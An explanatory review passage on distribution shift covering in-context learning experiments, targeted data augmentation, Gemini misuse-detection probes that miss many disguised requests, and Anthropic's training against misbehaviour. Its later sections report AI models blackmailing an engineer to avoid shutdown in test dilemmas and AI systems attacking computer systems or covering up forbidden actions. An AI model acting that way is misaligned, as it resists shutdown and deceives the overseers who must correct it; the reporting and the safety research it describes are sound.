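*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested how many tasks a model must be trained on before it can learn new ones from a prompt. Each task was a linear function of eight coordinates. The researchers varied the number of functions in training from a few to about a million, and gave the model up to 16 noisy examples per prompt.

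They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One uses only the functions on the training list and weights each by how well it fits the examples, like the predictor limited to slopes of −1, 0 and 1. The other is ridge regression, the best method when any function from the normal distribution is possible.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on functions from the list and poorly on new ones. As the number of functions grew, it behaved more like ridge regression, and with enough of them it did about as well on new functions.

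Further training had opposite effects depending on whether the model was trained on few or many functions, with the change somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Below this range, more examples of the same functions made the model rely more on the list. Above it, more examples made the model behave more like ridge regression, even though relying on the list would have given a lower training error. More data therefore helped with new tasks only if the data were varied enough.

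The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coordinates doubled, and it was lower for a smaller transformer. Raventós and colleagues take the result as evidence that in-context learning can go beyond the training tasks. But their new functions were all linear and came from the same distribution as the training functions, so the model only had to generalise to new functions of the same kind.

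In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested what happens outside such a family. They first trained a transformer on an even mixture of two kinds of linear function, one using all 20 coordinates and the other using only two. The model identified the kind of function from the examples in the prompt and did about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. A model trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

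They then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves. It could continue either from a few points, but its predictions became erratic when the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave and both parts contributed substantially. When one part dominated the sum, the predictions were reasonable.

The same happened with waves much faster or slower than those in training. The model handled fairly rare frequencies well but failed at frequencies it had almost never seen. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that the model was good at choosing among known families of functions but found little evidence that it could learn a new one.

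### Changing the attention temperature

If a distribution shift makes a model use the examples in its prompt incorrectly, it may be possible to correct the error without retraining the model. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) does this by changing one number in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the prompt influences the output.

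A transformer gives each part of the prompt a score, divides the scores by a number called the attention temperature, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the parts with the highest scores, and raising it spreads the weight more evenly. This differs from the temperature setting in chatbots, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next word.

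Demir and Doğan derived the best temperature for a simplified transformer that does linear regression. In training, the inputs and slopes have variance 1 and the temperature is 1. If the inputs then have variance a and the slopes variance b, the best temperature is approximately

a + (σ²/b + a × d) / l

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of coordinates and l is the length of the prompt in examples. In a long prompt, the second term nearly vanishes, so the best temperature is simply a. The reason is that the model's weights still assume inputs with variance 1. If the variance triples, the model overestimates the slopes by a factor of about three, and dividing by a temperature of 3 corrects this.

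Noise also raises the best temperature, mainly in short prompts. But when the prompt has as many examples as there are coordinates, the formula gives a temperature of about 2 even with no shift and almost no noise. So some of the benefit in short prompts probably comes from correcting a weakness in the simplified model that is unrelated to shift.

The adjustment also helped when Demir and Doğan tripled the variance of the inputs to a full transformer that Garg and colleagues had trained on regression. They also tested it on an LLM, Llama 2 7B, by giving it science questions with supporting passages and replacing some of the answers in the demonstrations with wrong but related ones. They chose the temperature by a rule of thumb based on the average and spread of the attention scores, which improved the model's accuracy. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers in the demonstrations.

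Demir and Doğan call the rule and its results preliminary. Wrong answers in the demonstrations are also a special kind of shift, so the test does not show that changing the temperature would help a model with unfamiliar questions when its demonstrations are correct.

### From regression to language

The regression results are better evidence about what transformers can do than about what LLMs do. The small transformers were trained only on prompts in the test format, each with a series of examples from a single function. LLMs learn mostly from ordinary text, which rarely has that format. The demonstrations in LLM prompts also contain words like "positive", whose meaning the model has already learned from that text, whereas the numbers in a regression prompt have no such meaning.

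It is also unclear what counts as a family of tasks in language. Sorting kitchen reviews could be a new task or a familiar one with new words, so nobody can say whether an LLM has passed the equivalent of 16,384 functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model that treated numbers as separate symbols, the way a language model treats pieces of words, but it barely learned.

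The exact thresholds and error rates therefore don't apply to LLMs. But the experiments suggest checking whether demonstrations mainly help a model choose among tasks it has already learned, and whether models with broader pretraining are better at learning new ones.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found strong evidence for the first. It tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. In one condition, each of the 16 demonstrations had a random label, so a review calling a film superb might be labelled "negative".

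Replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, and the models usually still did better than with no demonstrations. They could hardly have learned which reviews were positive from random labels, so they must have been able to classify them already. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are still correct by chance. But even when every label was wrong, one model kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification, while another, GPT-J, lost nearly 10%.

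Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models chose answers in the usual way. The models seem to have inferred from the demonstrations what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. Si and colleagues found that the source of the demonstrations hardly mattered, but their demonstrations came from other datasets for the same task.

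Min, Lyu and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may fail when a task requires a link between inputs and labels that the model did not learn in pretraining. If so, demonstrations would be a limited remedy for distribution shift. They could help a model identify the task as classifying sentiment in kitchen reviews, but might not teach it that "unpredictable" is a complaint about a toaster.

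### Larger models can learn new links

That conclusion was too pessimistic for larger models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that "positive" meant negative, and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that learned the new meaning would score well below 50%.

Small models mostly stayed near or above chance even when every label was reversed. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the demonstrations against its prior. Larger models also lost less accuracy when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", which they could use only by learning from the examples. The largest GPT-3 model behaved like the small models in these tests. It was also the largest model that Min, Lyu and colleagues tested, which may help explain why their study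 found so little learning.

Following demonstrations more closely need not make a model fragile. Large models remained accurate with Qiu and colleagues' edited demonstrations, whose labels were correct.

Further training can strengthen the prior again. With every label reversed, the base versions of Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, while versions tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. But the tuned versions were better at learning unrelated labels, especially the smallest, which gained 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seems to help a model learn new associations while making it less likely to override those it already has.

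Later studies confirm that reversed labels are hard to learn, at least for smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually do significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small LLMs gave the reversed label for 51.6% of examples in one set of film reviews and 52.6% in another, about what guessing would produce. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that transformers and newer designs that use little or no attention all learned reversed labels to some extent on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The transformers gained most from extra examples.

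### Familiar words and missing labels

A model's prior can also mislead it when the demonstrations are correctly labelled. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J four news articles as demonstrations, one each for world, sports, business and technology. The model then had to label an article about a video game, for which the correct answer was "technology". When most of the demonstrations related to business, such as a sports article on a racing driver's deal with a new team, GPT-J answered "business". When they related more to sport, it answered "sports", even though the labels and their order were the same.

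In what Jang and colleagues call the demonstration shortcut, the model relies on what it already associates with the words in the demonstrations and makes too little use of the labels. Across 100 test articles, GPT-J gave each of the four labels its highest average probability when the demonstrations leaned towards that topic.

To correct for this, the researchers measure which labels the demonstrations favour. They present each demonstration's text as if it were the question, once normally and once with its words shuffled, and keep the other demonstrations in the prompt. They average the resulting label probabilities and divide the model's probabilities for the real question by these averages. If the demonstrations make "business" likely for almost any text, the correction makes that answer less likely.

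Over 27 datasets, the correction raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.48 to 0.60, and from 0.40 to 0.49 when arbitrary numbers replaced the labels. With random words from the test set instead of the shuffled texts, the scores were still 0.57 and 0.46, so most of the gain did not depend on shuffling the demonstrations themselves. The correction needs access to the model's probabilities, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

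Demonstrations can also override knowledge a model already has. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat". On descriptions of dogs, accuracy fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog", but 0% when none was.

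Liu also labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models then gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. In a small Llama model tested with only "cat" labels, the middle layers still contained the correct answer, but the later layers overrode it. The tests were small and artificial, and a prompt in which every answer is "cat" does give a model reason to predict "cat" again. Still, the film magazine should include every possible label among the demonstrations, since a small model may otherwise never give the correct answer, even when its middle layers contain it.

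## Which added data carries over to unseen shifts?

Added data helps most on unseen shifts when it varies the features that differ between sources but don't affect the answer, and preserves the features that do affect it. This is easier to do with photographs than with text. Language models trained on answers that give good reasons have generalized better than those trained on examples that merely resemble the test.

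### What an augmentation should leave alone

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied which alterations help a model with domains, or sources of data, that it has never seen. In one task, the model names the animal in a photograph from a fixed wildlife camera. Each camera is a domain, and all the test photographs come from new cameras.

The animal is a robust feature that looks much the same on every camera. The direction it faces is noise, unrelated to either the species or the camera. The background differs between cameras, and part of it is useful, because an elephant is far more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. This clue is sometimes necessary because many of the animals are blurred or half hidden. The number of trees in view also differs between cameras, but it is a spurious feature.

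Generic augmentation, such as mirroring a photograph, changes only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including both the habitat and the trees. Targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious differences. Gao and colleagues did this by cutting out each animal and pasting it onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species, which changed the trees but roughly preserved the habitat.

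### Why more examples cannot replace more domains

Suppose a model is trained on photographs from only three cameras. It can identify each camera by the trees in view and infer the habitat from that, which will cause errors on a fourth camera with similar trees in a different habitat. A million more photographs from the same three cameras would strengthen the link between those trees and those habitats, but photographs from new cameras would weaken it.

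Gao and colleagues put this into a linear model. Each domain has hidden robust attributes μ_r and hidden spurious attributes μ_s, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². Each example contains noisy versions of both:

x_r = μ_r + noise

x_s = μ_s + noise

This noise has variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is large when examples from the same domain resemble each other much more than they resemble examples from elsewhere. The label is

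y = β_o·x_o + β_r·μ_r + noise

where x_o describes the object itself, such as the animal, and β_o and β_r are the true weights. The spurious attributes do not affect y. But the predictor never observes μ_r directly, so with few training domains it can improve its guess by using x_s to work out which domain an example came from.

The excess risk is the average squared error on new domains beyond that of the best possible linear predictor. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of features that differ between domains, and k the number of those that are robust. Also let

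C = τ²‖β_r‖² × γ²/(1 + γ²)

With unlimited examples from each domain, the results are:

| Augmentation | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| None or generic | at least C(1 − D/p), if D is less than p |
| Domain-invariant | C |
| Targeted | at most C[1/D + 2(k + 2) ln(4Dk) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] |

In the last row, r can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D is greater than 2(k + 2) ln(4Dk)/(1 − r)².

Take 250 training domains, 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones, a variance ratio γ² of 10, and τ²‖β_r‖² equal to 1. Then C is 10/11, or about 0.91. Without augmentation, the excess risk is at least

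0.91 × (1 − 250/505) = 0.46

For targeted augmentation, r = 0.3 is allowed, because it requires only 244 domains. The excess risk is then at most

0.91 × [1/250 + 2 × 7 × ln(5000)/(250 × 16)] = 0.91 × (0.004 + 0.030) = 0.031

With domain-invariant augmentation it is 0.91, the worst of all, because the predictor has learned to ignore the habitat along with the trees.

The lower bound for training without augmentation arises because the features that differ between domains can vary in 505 independent directions, and 250 training domains cover at most 250 of them. On average, 255/505 of the useful signal lies in directions that the training domains do not cover, and the predictor gives that part no weight. Targeted augmentation makes the predictor ignore the spurious features. This leaves only five directions, and 250 domains are far more than enough to cover them.

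These formulas assume unlimited examples, so the number of examples does not appear in them. Generic augmentation doesn't help here because a predictor with unlimited examples has already learned to ignore the noise. A predictor without augmentation would need at least 488 domains to match the 0.031 that targeted augmentation guarantees.

Real datasets are finite, so Gao and colleagues also simulated this case with limited examples. With 100,000 examples in total, the results followed the theory. With only 5,000, generic augmentation did reduce the error on new domains, because it stopped the predictor from using noise to memorise individual examples. Targeted augmentation was still clearly better than generic augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation gave lower error than generic augmentation or no augmentation when there were few domains, but higher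 error than either when there were many.

### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

The researchers tested the idea on three real tasks. The wildlife photographs came from 243 training cameras. The tissue slides for detecting tumours came from three training hospitals, which stain their slides different colours. The researchers varied the colour but preserved signs of how advanced the cancer was, which also differ between hospitals but help to identify tumours. To recognise birds in recordings from nine microphones, they pasted each call onto other recordings from the same region, so that local insect noise could still indicate the habitat.

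Targeted augmentation beat the best competing method on all three. Its F1 was 36.5% versus 33.3% on new cameras and 37.8% versus 31.8% on new microphones, and its accuracy was 90.5% versus 75.3% on new hospitals. On the wildlife photographs, targeted augmentation also gave models effective robustness, while generic augmentations only moved them along the usual line. Methods that train a model to ignore its domain also put models above the line, but mostly with lower OOD scores than ordinary training.

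To check that preserving the habitat mattered, Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with backgrounds from anywhere. These are the F1 scores on new domains, in percent:

| Task | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird recordings | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Matching the background helped in both tasks, but more than half of the gain came from changing the background, whether or not it matched. This result favours indiscriminate augmentation more than the worked example did, where randomising everything was worse than doing nothing. It is closer to the result of the simulation in which both examples and domains were scarce. A developer who cannot separate the robust from the spurious part of a background may therefore still gain by varying all of it.

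The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Targeted augmentation raised its F1 on new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5% and its accuracy on new hospitals from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better on both tasks than the smaller networks did with it.

### What is the spurious part of a text?

A program can cut an animal out of a photograph because the animal and the background occupy different pixels, but in a text the same words often reveal the source and determine the label. Suppose the film magazine trains its classifier on reviews from ten websites and wants it to work on an eleventh. If each site has its own standard sign-off, a program can swap the sign-offs, since they have nothing to do with the films. But if a reviewer on one site writes "this slaps", the slang identifies the site and is also the only praise in the sentence, so removing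 it to hide the source also removes the evidence for the label.

Whether an alteration is targeted also depends on the shift. Some websites have more misspellings than others, and misspellings rarely affect sentiment, so training on typos is a targeted augmentation for a shift towards text with more misspellings. The same typos only add noise for a shift from films to kitchen goods. That would explain why training on random character errors helped translation models with real misspellings but did almost nothing for Reddit posts. The linear model also suggests that generic edits help mainly when examples are scarce, which fits their small effect on pretrained encoders.

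Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) doesn't require identifying the spurious part of the input, but incomplete edits teach the model to ignore robust features, as domain-invariant augmentation does. The closest equivalent of targeted augmentation in text is probably Song and colleagues' stricter rewriting prompt, which changes a comment's style but keeps its insults.

### New passages or new questions?

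An LLM can also write new examples. In *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, Chowdhury and Chadha (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions from SQuAD and asked it to write a paragraph answering each one. A smaller model trained on SQuAD then wrote new questions and answers about each paragraph. The researchers filtered these for consistency and combined them with the original data in equal amounts.

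They trained RoBERTa-base on the result and tested it on the news, Reddit and Amazon passages that Miller and colleagues had collected. For comparison, they also generated new questions about SQuAD's existing passages, and about other passages from Wikipedia, which is SQuAD's own source. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | SQuAD | News | Reddit | Amazon |
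|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| SQuAD + new questions on its passages | 91.5 | 85.7 | – | 77.4 |
| SQuAD + questions on other Wikipedia passages | 93.4 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| SQuAD + generated passages and questions | 92.7 | 88.9 | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Generated passages and questions only | 79.5 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 72.4 |

Adding new questions about existing passages raised the score on SQuAD but lowered it on news and Amazon reviews. Adding generated passages with questions about them raised every score. In the linear model's terms, more questions about the same passages are like more photographs from the same cameras, whereas new passages can introduce new topics and wording.

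However, the gain on SQuAD was 2.3 points. According to the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found, a model that improves that much on SQuAD should improve by about 2.3 points on news, 2.7 on Reddit and 3.1 on Amazon. The actual gains were 2.5, 1.6 and 0.4. The generated passages therefore made RoBERTa more accurate but added no clear effective robustness, and on Reddit and Amazon the model did worse than its SQuAD score predicts. GPT-3.5 was answering SQuAD's factual questions, so its paragraphs probably resembled an encyclopedia more than a product review.

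The comparison with other Wikipedia passages is also less clear than it looks. Adding those passages lowered F1 on news by 7.0 points but raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 76.1% to 78.1%. The two measures usually rise and fall together, so one figure may be wrong. Adding new questions on old passages lowered both measures on news and Amazon, so that result is more reliable.

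Chowdhury and Chadha also varied the amount of generated data. Halving it brought smaller gains on news and almost none on Reddit and Amazon. Doubling it raised the Amazon score to 80.9 but slightly lowered the news and Reddit scores. They see the model trained only on generated data as a further sign of robustness because its scores fell less between SQuAD and the other datasets. But it scored at least seven points lower than the SQuAD model on every test.

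### Long prompts and a misuse detector

Google encountered a distribution shift when building a system to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) as input. Gemini computes these anyway, so running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model check every prompt.

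The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens (pieces of words). They also tested them on conversations that became harmful over several turns and on requests disguised to evade detection. They also trained one probe, which uses attention, with long prompts. These are some of the error rates, in percent:

| Probe and training data | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, conversations | Missed, disguised |
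|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, short prompts | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention, long prompts added | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Rolling windows, short prompts | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |

Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated misses on long prompts but caused a few false alarms. It helped less with the other shifts. Misses fell by seven or eight percentage points on conversations and disguised requests, but rose from 2.4% to 3.3% on a separate set of known ways to evade safeguards. The probes had already been trained on some harmful conversations, but these made up only 41 of the roughly 3,200 training examples, which may be too few.

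Training on long prompts was also 22 times as expensive, because their activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The rolling-window probe achieved nearly the same result without training on long prompts. It scores short stretches of the prompt and takes the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute a harmful passage. The researchers knew that length should not affect the answer, and they built this into the probe's design instead of teaching it through data. This works only when developers can identify the spurious feature in advance.

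Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data. The comparison above supports this for shifts in length, but it gives little evidence about which data would help with disguised requests. Every probe in the table missed more than a third of those requests.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic's attempts to correct misbehaviour in its Claude models provide a test of generated training data on a much wider shift. The company had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took unethical actions to pursue a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of added data, all written by language models, mostly by training Claude Sonnet 4. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three such dilemmas:

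| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, unethical option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, declined with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set of similar dilemmas, the model always behaved well but often didn't discuss the unethical option. To get better answers, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers discussed why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them worked much better, although the final decisions were the same.

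But success on the dilemmas did not carry over to separate automated audits of the model's behaviour in other situations. Training directly on a test can therefore hide a problem, because the test no longer detects it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in other ways.

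The advice data looked quite different from the test. A user described a dilemma they faced, such as a dispute over the copyright of AI-generated content, and the model, which had no tools, only gave advice. Yet 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test's, and the model trained on the advice had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour in the audits among the experimental models.

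The quality of the answers seems to have mattered more than the unfamiliar setting. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, training on the same kind of advice left misaligned behaviour at 19%, close to where it started. Compared with the full process, leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misaligned behaviour only to 2%.

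Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In another set of experiments, training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, and that the stories change its predictions about how AIs behave.

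One of their smaller experiments comes close to targeted augmentation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations without tools, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to the training conversations, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. The model's behavior on the dilemmas improved by a small but significant amount, as one would expect if it had previously learned to behave well only when no tools were present.

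### How far does this reach?

Other results on alignment training are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs partway through its training. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests with conversations and tools, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. Both the documents and the models differed from Anthropic's, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

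Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about how it should behave can change what it learns later. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values. A few examples of good behaviour are compatible with many principles, and the documents seem to influence which one the model adopts.

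Training designed to raise test scores can also carry over to unseen shifts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery, by repeatedly trying to improve scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that fit only one.

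By December 2026, Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in its production models for several generations. Even so, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update describes research plans and does not test particular training data. It mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and it makes understanding how training generalises a team priority.
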